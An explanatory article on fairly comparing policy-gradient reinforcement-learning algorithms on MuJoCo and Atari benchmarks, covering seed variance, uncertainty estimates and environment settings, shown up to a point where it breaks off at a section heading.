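# Comparing policy-gradient algorithms fairly on MuJoCo and Atari: seeds, averaging and few-run learning curves

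## Policy-gradient algorithms, MuJoCo and Atari

Policy-gradient algorithms are methods for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers usually compare them on simulated robots that must learn to run, hop or swim in the physics engine MuJoCo, and on video games for the Atari 2600 console. In a typical paper, they train a new algorithm and a few older ones a handful of times on each task, average the scores, and claim an improvement where the new algorithm's average is higher. Whether the averages support that claim depends on how much they would change if the training were repeated, and on scoring decisions that results tables seldom show.

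### Agents, returns and the policy gradient

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard setting, in which an agent (the learning program) interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives the current state, picks an action, and gets back a new state and a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of picking each available action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the robot falls, the game ends or time runs out. The return is the total reward collected in one episode, and this is what the benchmarks record. During training, most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor, commonly 0.99 per step. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, regard that discount as part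 of the algorithm when the task itself has none, and would score the agent on the undiscounted return.

A neural network usually represents the policy, and its weights determine π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. A policy-gradient algorithm lets the current policy act for a while, estimates which change to the weights would raise the expected return, and takes a step in that direction. The most common estimator, in the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give, is

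ĝ = average over steps t of [ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in weight space that most increases the probability of the action the agent took. Âₜ estimates that action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's usual behaviour from the same state. Suppose the policy collects 100 more points on average from some position, and this time the agent jumps and collects 130. The jump has an estimated advantage of +30, so the update makes it more probable. If the agent had collected 80, the estimate would be −20 and the update would make the jump less probable. A single estimate is unreliable because later actions and luck also affect the score, so the algorithm averages over many steps.

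The original version, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE of 1992, used the raw return instead of the advantage. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state keeps the gradient estimate correct on average and can make it much less noisy. Many algorithms learn this baseline with a second network, the critic, which predicts the return. The policy is called the actor, and algorithms that train both are called actor-critic methods.

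### The algorithms in the comparisons

A2C (advantage actor-critic) is the simplest of them. It is based on A3C, by Mnih and colleagues, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and each updates the shared weights whenever it finishes a short segment of play. A2C waits until every copy has finished its segment, averages over all of them and makes one update. OpenAI released an implementation of A2C and found that it performed better than the company's asynchronous versions. A2C discards the data after each update because the estimator above assumes that the current policy chose the actions. Algorithms with this restriction are called on-policy, and they need a lot of new data.

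TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits the size of each step, because too large a step can ruin the policy that gathers data for the next update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses the ratio r of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. TRPO maximises the average of r · Â while keeping the average KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much they differ, below a fixed limit. A related procedure, which subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, has been proven never to make the policy worse. The penalty's coefficient includes the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 39,600, which would permit only tiny steps. In practice, TRPO uses the fixed limit instead of the penalty and no longer has that guarantee.

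PPO (proximal policy optimization), from the 2017 paper, gets a similar effect with less machinery. It maximises a clipped objective:

average over steps t of min( rₜ · Âₜ , clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ )

The clip function cuts the ratio off at the two bounds, and ε is typically 0.2. For an action with positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until r reaches 1.2, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. For an action with negative advantage, the gain from lowering its probability stops at r = 0.8. Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided. If an update has made a bad action more probable, say r = 1.5, the objective counts the full loss and the next step pushes the probability back down. With the incentive for large changes gone, PPO can go over the same batch of data several times: ten passes in the paper's MuJoCo experiments, three on Atari. (Some authors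 also clip rewards or final scores. Those are separate operations.)

PPO and A2C are closely related. At the start of PPO's first pass over a batch, the new and old policies are identical, so r = 1 and there is nothing to clip. In *A2C is a special case of PPO*, Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) restricted PPO to a single pass over the whole batch, gave it A2C's optimiser and other settings, and trained both programs for 3,000 steps on a pole-balancing task. Both produced the same network. On their reading, a table in which PPO beats A2C compares two sets of hyperparameters (the settings a researcher fixes before training) for one algorithm.

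*Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (Wang, Bapst and colleagues, 2016) introduces ACER, an off-policy algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Because an older policy chose the stored actions, ACER weights each one by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. These weights can become very large, so ACER truncates them and adds a term to correct the resulting bias. It also keeps each new policy near a running average of earlier ones.

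Three more off-policy actor-critic methods are common in MuJoCo comparisons. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG, in which the policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities. The critic scores state-action pairs, and training shifts the action in the direction that raises the score. This tends to exploit the critic's errors, because training moves the policy toward actions the critic scores too highly. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) therefore introduced TD3, which trains two critics, uses the lower of their estimates, and updates the policy less often. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, which returns to a random policy and adds an entropy bonus, so that the agent seeks reward while acting as randomly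 as it can.

### The two benchmarks

The MuJoCo tasks in most papers come from OpenAI Gym, a 2016 collection of environments, or its successor, Gymnasium. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) also offered a collection of 31 tasks, but Gym's tasks had become the de facto standard by the time *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced a rival set. The four Gym tasks that recur are HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a flat plane; Hopper, a single leg; Walker2d, a pair of legs; and Swimmer, a short chain of links in a fluid. An action is a list of real numbers, the torques at the joints, and the policy network commonly outputs the mean of a bell curve from which the agent draws each torque. The reward is mostly for forward speed. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and Hopper and Walker2d end early if the robot falls.

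Returns on these tasks have no common scale. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained several algorithms five times on each task, with these mean returns:

| Task | TRPO | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,254.5 | 3,043 | 5,037 |
| Hopper | 2,965 | 2,715 | 1,632 |
| Walker2d | 3,072 | 2,926 | 1,582 |
| Swimmer | 214 | 107 | 31 |

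These results are for 2017 implementations, so they should not be read as a current ranking. They show how much the choice of task matters, since DDPG leads on HalfCheetah and comes last of the three on every other task. The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing the task. Henderson and colleagues noticed that a swimmer can score about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming properly, which is more than PPO's average of 107. On Hopper, an agent that only stays upright for the full episode scores roughly 1,000, because the task gives a bonus for every step survived.

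The Atari benchmark is the Arcade Learning Environment, a simulator for Atari 2600 games. The agent usually sees images of the screen and chooses among at most 18 joystick actions, and its reward is the change in the game's score. Papers report results on dozens of games, with 57 for Wang and colleagues and 49 in the PPO paper. Each game has its own scoring system. PPO's average final score in 2017 was 20.7 on Pong, where 21 is the maximum, and 2,311,815 on Atlantis. Atlantis and a few other games would dominate a plain average, so researchers rescale scores before combining them.

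Both benchmarks are still in use. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 11 MuJoCo tasks from Gymnasium. That is far more runs than is normal. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve new reinforcement-learning algorithms, reports results over three seeds.

### Runs, seeds and uncertainty

A run is one complete training of an algorithm on one task, from fresh initial weights. A seed is the number that initializes the run's random number generators. With a different seed, the network begins with different weights, the agent tries different actions, and the environment may respond differently. The agent produces its own training data, so an early difference affects what it learns afterwards.

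*RLDISCOVER* reports the return of each run. For example, three seeds in its PPO group on Hopper gave returns of 3575.1, 3444.4 and 3556.9, each from 20 evaluation episodes after a million training steps. Their sample mean, 3525.5, estimates the true mean, which is the average return over infinitely many runs.

The standard deviation measures how widely the runs scatter. The three returns differ from their mean by 49.6, −81.1 and 31.4. Dividing the sum of the squares of these differences by the number of runs minus one, then taking the square root, gives a standard deviation of 70.8. The standard error measures how far the sample mean is likely to be from the true mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 70.8/√3 = 40.9.

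A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, it would contain the true mean 95% of the time. The usual method takes the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. Patterson and colleagues give the multiplier as 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. Here the interval is 3525.5 ± 176, or about 3350 to 3701. The method assumes that returns roughly follow a bell curve, and often they don't. When Tanaka and Mahmood tested their PPO and SAC results, only about 32% showed no significant departure from one.

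With ten runs and the same scatter, the standard deviation would still be about 71, but the standard error would drop to 22 and the interval to ± 51. The standard deviation measures how much the algorithm's returns vary between runs, while the other two measure how precisely the experiment estimates its mean return. Papers print any of these after a ± sign. The three Hopper runs could appear as 3525 ± 71, ± 41 or ± 176, and *RLDISCOVER*, which divides by three instead of two inside the square root, would print ± 58. A reader who mistakes the ± 41 for a 95% interval will be badly overconfident, because with three runs a range of one standard error either side contains the true mean only about 58% of the time, even if returns are normally distributed. These three runs agree more closely than any others in the *RLDISCOVER* table, so the gaps between these figures would be wider for the other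 results.

Counting evaluation episodes does not increase the number of independent training runs. Three runs with 20 evaluation episodes each produce 60 returns, but the 20 episodes of one run all come from the same trained network, so an unlucky start affects all 20. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and a trained agent to one animal. Sending one rat through the maze 20 times measures that rat well but provides very little information about the subspecies.

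The arithmetic makes the same point. Let B be the variance (the squared standard deviation) between the true averages of different runs, and W the variance between episodes within a run. With n runs of m episodes each, the variance of the overall mean is

B/n + W/(n · m)

Extra episodes shrink only the second term. If the standard deviation is 70 between runs and, for illustration, 200 between episodes, three runs of 20 episodes each give a standard error of 48. Raising the episodes to 2,000 per run reduces it to about 40, and further episodes barely help. Thirty runs of 20 episodes each reduce it to 15. A researcher who treated the 6,000 episodes from three runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.7, which is too small by a factor of 15. The number of episodes is the right sample size for measuring how good one trained agent is, but a claim that one algorithm beats another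 concerns all the agents the two algorithms would produce, so its sample size is the number of runs.

### From training run to published claim

A researcher makes many choices before claiming that one algorithm outperforms another. Some come before any training: which implementation of each algorithm to use, how much effort to spend tuning each one, which tasks to include and under what rules, how long to train, and how many seeds to run. The researcher then reduces each run to a number, which means choosing the episodes to average over. On Atari, PPO won more games than ACER in the 2017 paper when the average covered all of training, and fewer when it covered the last 100 episodes. Next the researcher combines the runs on each task, perhaps draws a learning curve (return plotted against the amount of training), puts the tasks on a common scale and merges them into a summary. For each setting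 in their MuJoCo comparison of objectives, Schulman and colleagues reduced 21 runs, three on each of seven tasks, to a single number. Finally, the researcher decides how large a gap between two such numbers must be to count as a difference between the algorithms.

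## How much runs of the same algorithm differ

In deep reinforcement learning, runs of the same algorithm often perform very differently. Tanaka and Mahmood found that 30% of PPO's runs failed to learn to swing a pendulum upright, even though only the seed changed between runs.

### Where the differences come from

The seed sets the initial weights and the agent's random choices, and it can also affect the environment. Gym's MuJoCo tasks start each episode from a slightly different pose, and many Atari experiments use sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Most algorithms also learn from small random portions of their data, called minibatches. In Tanaka and Mahmood's set-up, PPO collects 8,192 steps, splits them into 32 minibatches, and goes through the whole batch ten times. That makes about 390,000 updates over 10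 million steps, and the seed determines which data each update uses.

Runs can differ even when they use the same random numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from one execution to the next. Computers round after every addition, so the order can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used deep-learning library PyTorch, also describes an optional feature that times several methods of computing the same operation and keeps the fastest. Because timings fluctuate, it may pick a different method next time.

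Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these sources one at a time. They used DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action instead of learning a policy directly, and wrote a version that produced exactly the same network every time on the same machine. Then they let a single source vary and trained five agents on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps. These are the final scores, with each agent's score averaged over 100 games:

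| What varied | Mean | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Sticky actions | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |

The percentages come from one game and a value-based algorithm, so they don't carry over to PPO. They are also rough because, even if scores follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from five runs extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Minibatch sampling appears to have little effect in the table, but when Nagarajan and colleagues took each agent's best score during training instead of its final one, minibatch sampling had the largest standard deviation (33), because one agent had briefly scored over 200. The ranking of the sources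 is therefore weak evidence, but each source, including GPU rounding errors, was enough by itself to produce different agents.

### How a small difference grows

A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own training data, whereas in supervised learning the dataset stays the same whatever the network does. Small differences between runs can therefore grow. Suppose a rounding error changes the last digit of one weight. This has no visible effect until two actions are so nearly tied that the change tips the choice, and the agent ends up in a different state. Its next batch then contains different experience, so the next update differs by far more than a rounding error, and the new policy collects data that differ even more. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. When only GPU arithmetic varied, their agents had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps before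 the first actions diverged. Whichever source of variation they tested, the spread in scores was small early in training and grew later.

Simulated physics also amplifies small differences between runs. According to MuJoCo's documentation, any numerical difference between two states will become significant as the simulation continues, especially where bodies touch. If a foot lands a moment earlier, the forces on the whole leg change. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises a theorem about when this affects learning. Suppose a small gap between two nearly identical trajectories grows like e^(λt) after t steps, where λ is the rate of separation, while discounting shrinks later rewards like γᵗ. If λ is below −ln γ, a small change to the policy has a correspondingly small effect on the expected return. If λ is above that threshold, the return can be a fractal function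 of the weights, and a single policy update can change the total reward substantially. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.01, so this can happen when gaps grow by little more than 1% per step.

Supervised training runs, however, can evidently reach different weights and still perform equally well. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ early in ordinary network training can lead to a substantially different final network. But when Tanaka and Mahmood trained image classifiers and an object detector 100 times each, each model's accuracy was nearly the same across runs. A likely reason that reinforcement learning runs differ more is that a poor policy also gathers poor data, and may never gather the experience it needs to improve.

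Algorithms differ in how well they recover from a disturbance. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) describes an experiment on HalfCheetah with one spike in the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update. PPO, SAC and TD3 had reached comparable returns before the spike. Afterwards, PPO's training collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 kept learning.

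*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) found little evidence that unlucky initial weights cause bad runs. The researchers ran an actor-critic agent that learns from images 40 times on each of five tasks chosen for their unusually high variance. On a walking task, most of the spread came from a few runs that failed to learn early on and never caught up. The researchers then trained pairs of runs that shared initial weights and early experience, with all other randomness independent. If some starting points were lucky, the two runs in a pair should have had similar scores, but the correlation between them was close to zero.

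This is compatible with the Breakout table, where initial weights had a large effect. Changing the weights was enough to change the outcome in Breakout, even though the paired runs show that runs with the same weights can still end differently. Bjorck and colleagues traced the failures to the network's outputs, which grew so large that every action sat at the limit of its range, where the learning signal almost vanishes. Rescaling an internal layer to a fixed size, together with other fixes, cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks by more than a factor of three, which means that a large part of the variation came from the way the agent was built.

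### What fixing the seed can do

With enough care, a researcher can make a run repeatable by fixing the seed. *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on a training framework built on the Gazebo robot simulator, includes five runs of a hovering task with the same seed. All five had a final return of 18.43 and identical weights at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

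That repeatability depends on keeping the hardware and software the same. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds. It offers deterministic versions of many operations, but these are often slower. MuJoCo guarantees exact repetition only within one version of the simulator. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two machines with different GPUs and software versions, each machine reproduced its own learning curve exactly, but the two curves differed.

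Even a perfectly repeatable run is only one draw from the range of results the algorithm can produce. The five identical hovering runs have a standard deviation of zero, but they amount to a sample of one. Fixing the seed helps with finding bugs and checking someone else's result, but it does not reduce the variation between seeds. There is also little reason to expect that giving two algorithms the same seeds will cancel out their luck. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between runs that shared a starting point and an algorithm, and two different algorithms have even less in common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore requires that others can trace the experiment, that the researcher measures the variance, and that the conclusions do not depend on one hidden seed. It does not require bit-for-bit identity.

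### One hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Measuring the variance properly takes many runs. Tanaka and Mahmood's June 2026 study used 11,800 runs of PPO and SAC, covering 48 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and the 11 from MuJoCo. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million, with one set of hyperparameters per algorithm. The score for a run was its average return over all training episodes, so it reflects both how fast the agent learned and how good it became.

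Some of the score distributions were roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped). Others had a single peak with a long tail on one side, because a few runs did much worse or much better than the rest. The remainder, including the one for the pendulum task, were bimodal, with two separate clusters of scores. With 100 runs, the test for a Gaussian distribution can detect fairly mild departures, so the two-thirds of results that failed it were not necessarily far from Gaussian, though the pendulum result clearly was.

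A simplified version of the pendulum case shows what the usual summaries do with such data. Suppose that 30 of 100 runs score 0 and the other 70 score 800. The mean is 560. The interquartile mean (IQM), the mean of the middle half of the runs, is 720, because it discards 25 of the 30 failures. Common ways of drawing the spread would give these ranges:

| Summary | Range |
|---|---|
| Mean ± standard error | 523 to 597 |
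| 95% bootstrap interval for the IQM | about 580 to 800 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 192 to 928 |
| Boxplot, 25th to 75th percentile | 0 to 800 |
| Boxplot whiskers, 5th to 95th percentile | 0 to 800 |

No run falls inside the standard-error band. Tanaka and Mahmood object to using such bands, or confidence intervals for the IQM, to show how much runs vary, because both shrink toward zero width as a researcher adds runs, however much the runs differ. The standard deviation measures spread, but here its band misses all 30 failures and extends above the best run. This happens whenever failures are the minority. If a share s of runs scores h and the rest score 0, the mean is s·h and the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s))·h, so the bottom of the band lies above 0 exactly when s is more than one half. The boxplot's whiskers cover both groups, and the study found that boxplots captured most of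 the data for all three shapes.

The authors therefore recommend percentiles. Their measure, min-max IPR-90, takes the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs and divides it by the range of possible returns on the task:

IPR-90 = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum − minimum)

Control Suite tasks have returns from 0 to 1,000, so the invented example scores 80%. MuJoCo tasks have no fixed range, so the paper uses the lowest and highest returns in its experiments (13 and 3,749 on Hopper). It suggests 5%, the largest value in its supervised-learning experiments, as a reasonable target. For learning curves, it recommends drawing every run faintly and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

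By this measure, PPO averaged 29% and SAC 20%. Two newer algorithms that learn a model of the environment and plan with it, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, averaged 12% and 18%. These averages cover only the 21 Control Suite tasks on which every algorithm's 95th percentile run scored at least 200, because an algorithm that fails on every run would have made the spread look small. Over the last 100,000 steps of training, PPO's figure was 33% and SAC's 25%, so the differences between runs don't come only from some runs learning sooner than others.

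The study also tested the layer rescaling from Bjorck and colleagues, alone and with another normalisation method. Both versions narrowed PPO's spread, especially the combination, but SAC's spread mostly stayed the same or widened. On five Atari games, DQN and its improved successor Rainbow both had large spreads, with IPR-90 values of 17% and 14%. Rainbow was still clearly better, since its 5th percentile runs averaged 49% of the scale and DQN's 95th percentile runs only 28%.

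IPR-90 has a weakness: it needs many runs. Five runs have only a 23% chance of including at least one from the algorithm's worst 5%, so a small experiment will usually understate the range. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge this problem but still prefer percentiles to a standard deviation at five runs, arguing that percentiles stay closer to the observed data.

### Earlier studies with five and ten runs

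Nobody had this much data when PPO was new. The 2017 means from Henderson and colleagues rest on five runs per task, and the paper gives a bootstrap interval for each. The bootstrap draws five results at random from the five available, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. After 10,000 repetitions, the spread of those means provides the 95% interval:

| Task | TRPO | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
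| HalfCheetah | 999 to 1,464 | 1,920 to 4,165 | 3,664 to 6,574 |
| Hopper | 2,854 to 3,076 | 2,589 to 2,847 | 607 to 2,370 |
| Walker2d | 2,957 to 3,183 | 2,514 to 3,361 | 901 to 2,174 |
| Swimmer | 141 to 287 | 101 to 118 | 21 to 46 |

A researcher who has measured the noise between runs on one task can't assume it will be the same on another. PPO's mean on HalfCheetah was 3,043, with an interval 74% as wide as the mean. TRPO's mean on Hopper was 2,965, with an interval 7.5% as wide as the mean. On Swimmer, though, TRPO had the wider interval relative to its mean, at 68% compared with PPO's 16%.

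The true uncertainty was probably larger, because the bootstrap tends to underestimate it with only five results. The usual interval based on the standard error would be about 1.6 times as wide, or roughly 1,300 to 4,800 for PPO on HalfCheetah. In the same paper, runs varied enough that two groups of five TRPO runs with identical settings produced clearly different average curves.

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) separated variation between trained Atari agents from variation within one agent. They trained A2C, PPO and a related algorithm, ACKTR, with ten seeds on each of five games, then had every trained agent play its game 100 times. On Q*bert, individual A2C agents had bimodal scores, with one cluster low and the other high. The overall mean, 2,425, was among the scores that occurred least often. PPO and ACKTR did not show this pattern on Q*bert, which suggests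 that the game was not the cause. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the scores of the ten agents, because different agents had settled at different levels. Testing a single agent more times would therefore reveal the Q*bert pattern, but finding the Space Invaders pattern requires training more agents.

On Breakout, the scores of one set of ten agents covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, but the mean was reported as 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2. The error is probably that small because it was calculated as if all 1,000 games were independent, although they came from only ten training runs. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the full distribution of scores for a few seeds. This takes little extra computation, because playing more games requires far less than training more agents.

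### When runs either succeed or fail

Bimodal results are especially awkward for small experiments. Suppose half of an algorithm's runs succeed and score 1,000, and the other half fail and score 0. Three independent runs all succeed with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8, and all fail with the same probability. So in 1 experiment out of 4, every run agrees:

| Successes in three runs | Probability | Mean | Standard deviation |
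|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 333 | 577 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 667 | 577 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1,000 | 0 |

The true mean is 500, but neither a single run nor the average of three can equal it. All three runs agree a quarter of the time. Their standard deviation is then zero, so the algorithm appears perfectly reliable, even though the average is wrong by 500 points. When the runs disagree, the usual 95% interval extends about 1,430 points either side of their mean, far beyond any possible score, so the experiment is almost uninformative.

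If a researcher compares this algorithm with an exact copy of itself, using three runs for each, the two means will be equal only 31% of the time. Otherwise, one copy will lead by at least 333 points. In about 1 in 32 of all such comparisons, one mean will be 1,000 and the other 0.

Rarer failures are easier to miss. At the 30% failure rate of PPO on the pendulum task, three runs all succeed 34% of the time, five runs 17%, and ten runs about 3%. A third of three-run experiments would therefore contain no sign that the algorithm ever fails. (How many runs are enough to detect a difference between two algorithms is a separate calculation, and depends on the size of the difference.)

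The mean also doesn't show how a new algorithm improved on the old one. If the average rises from 500 to 600, the share of successful runs may have gone from 50% to 60%, or each successful run may now score 1,200 instead of 1,000. Someone who can train ten agents and keep the best would much prefer the higher scores, while someone who can train only once may care more about the success rate. Reporting both the success rate and the average score of the successful runs lets readers see which one improved.

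## Environment rules, evaluation episodes and averaging windows

Two scores on Breakout or Hopper may come from different tasks, because Atari and MuJoCo both have settings that change a task's difficulty or the points available without changing its name. Researchers can also turn a finished run into a score in several ways, and the choice can change which algorithm scores higher even when the runs are identical.

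### Rules that change an Atari score

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, every game therefore began in the same state, and the same joystick actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could score well by memorising one good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) proposed sticky actions to prevent this. On each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating its last action instead of carrying out the agent's new choice. Most agents choose an action once every four frames, so the chance that a new choice never takes effect is only 1 in 256 (0.25⁴). More often, the action starts a frame or so late, which is enough to put a memorised sequence out of step with the game.

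To test the idea, the researchers used a deliberately crude program called the Brute. It records the action sequences it has tried and replays the best one so far, with occasional random changes. They ran it and DQN for 50 million frames on five games and averaged the scores of the last 100 episodes:

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
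|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored almost twice as much as DQN on Asterix, but with them it scored only a tenth of DQN's score. DQN's own score fell by 378 points with sticky actions, less than the standard deviation between its runs without them (420). The Brute led on only two of these five games, but in an earlier test with a different scoring method, it beat the best learning algorithm of the time on 45 of 55 games.

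Sticky actions also lower ordinary agents' scores on some games. Machado and colleagues found lower scores on Breakout, Gopher and Pong, which fits the low sticky-action scores in the previous section's Breakout experiment. In *Dopamine*, a paper on a software framework for Atari research, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow but left Rainbow ahead. Rankings can change with the settings, though. On Seaquest, an algorithm called C51 led by a wide margin when each algorithm ran with its published settings, but another algorithm, IQN, led when all of them ran with one common set, which included sticky actions. Several settings changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one was responsible.

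Some papers add randomness in other ways, such as waiting a random number of frames before the agent takes over, or starting from a position in a human player's game. Scores from these methods are not interchangeable with scores under sticky actions. For instance, waiting has no effect in Freeway, and an agent that takes over late in a human's game of Pong may not be able to reach the usual maximum of 21.

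Papers also differ in when an episode ends. Many Atari games give the player several lives. The original DQN agent treated each lost life as the end of a training episode, although its evaluation episodes lasted for the whole game. Ending training episodes this way teaches the agent that dying is bad, but it uses information about the game that other agents may not have. Castro and colleagues found that the choice could change scores dramatically, more so for Rainbow than for DQN. It can also cause a bookkeeping error. If an agent scores 60 points on each of five lives, a program that logs whole games records 300, and one that logs every life as an episode records 60.

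The set of available actions differs too. Many of the 18 joystick actions do nothing in a given game, so some researchers give the agent only the useful ones, which makes exploration easier. Others give it all 18. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) note in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that the reduced set for some games changed between versions of the standard Atari library, and they trace one failure to reproduce a Breakout score to this change.

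### Time limits and training length

Papers have commonly stopped an Atari episode after either 5 minutes of game time (18,000 frames) or 30 minutes. The limit matters most for good agents. On Atlantis, a trained agent may never die, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, and a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that several strong agents have nearly identical published scores on such games because they all reach the limit.

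They also call PPO's score of 2,311,815 on Atlantis "almost certainly wrong", since they think no agent could score that much in 30 minutes. The PPO paper gives no time limit, so a longer one may explain the score. In that case, the paper's comparison of PPO with A2C and ACER on Atlantis would still be fair if all three had the same limit, but PPO's score would not be comparable with one from a 30-minute game.

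Their own proposal removes the limit and ends an episode only after five minutes without any reward. They tested Rainbow and an improved version, Rainbow-IQN, with one run on most games. These are the median scores over 58 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%:

| Time limit | Rainbow | Rainbow-IQN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% |
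| None | 2.83% | 3.13% |

Rainbow-IQN is ahead in every row, but a reader who compared its 5-minute score from one paper with Rainbow's 30-minute score from another would see no difference.

The other rules had a larger combined effect. Rainbow's originally published scores give a median of 4.20% on this scale, also with a 30-minute limit. With sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lost lives, the median was 2.61%. This drop of 1.59 points is close to the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN under the same rules. Some of the drop may come from the new implementation or from having one run per game, rather than the rules.

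Atari papers count training length in either frames or timesteps. A frame is one image from the emulator, and a timestep is one decision by the agent. With one decision every four frames, the PPO paper's 10 million timesteps are 40 million frames. The usual budget for DQN and its successors is 200 million frames, or 50 million timesteps, five times as much. Misreading PPO's 10 million as frames would make the gap look twentyfold.

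Rankings can depend on that budget. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with a method that learns from hand-designed image features. After 10 million frames, DQN was better on fewer than 20% of 60 games, but by 100 million the two were comparable. Counting episodes instead of frames would make the comparison even less fair. In many games a better player survives longer, so an algorithm that improves early would get more training data from the same number of episodes.

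### MuJoCo versions and termination

A MuJoCo task carries its version in its name. Schulman and colleagues used Hopper-v1 and the other v1 tasks in 2017, as did Henderson and colleagues, while recent papers mostly use v4 or v5. Gymnasium's documentation lists what changed between those two, and the importance of the changes depends on the task:

| Task | Change from v4 to v5 |
|---|---|
| Walker2d | Both feet now have a friction of 1.9. Before, the right foot had 0.9 and slipped more easily. |
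| Hopper, Walker2d | The robot no longer earns the survival bonus on a step where it has fallen. |
| Ant | The agent now observes contact forces by default, which raises its input from 27 numbers to 105, and the reward includes a penalty for those forces. |
| HalfCheetah | No change to the physics or the reward. |

Under the default rules, the episode ends as soon as the robot falls, so the survival-bonus correction removes only one point per fall from returns that are often in the thousands. The changes to Walker2d and Ant, by contrast, alter the movement the agent has to learn or the information it learns from. Ant scores from v4 and v5 therefore belong in separate tables, even if the algorithm's code is the same.

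Termination rules affect the return directly. Hopper ends when the body drops below a height of 0.7 or leans by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Walker2d allows more lean, and HalfCheetah and Swimmer always run for the full 1,000 steps. A hopper that earns 3 points per step scores 1,200 if it falls after 400 steps and 3,000 if it never falls. Gymnasium lets researchers turn off early termination, and a fallen robot could then keep earning points by sliding forward. Raising the step limit from 1,000 to 2,000 would roughly double a good HalfCheetah score even if the robot ran the same way.

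### Turning a run into one number

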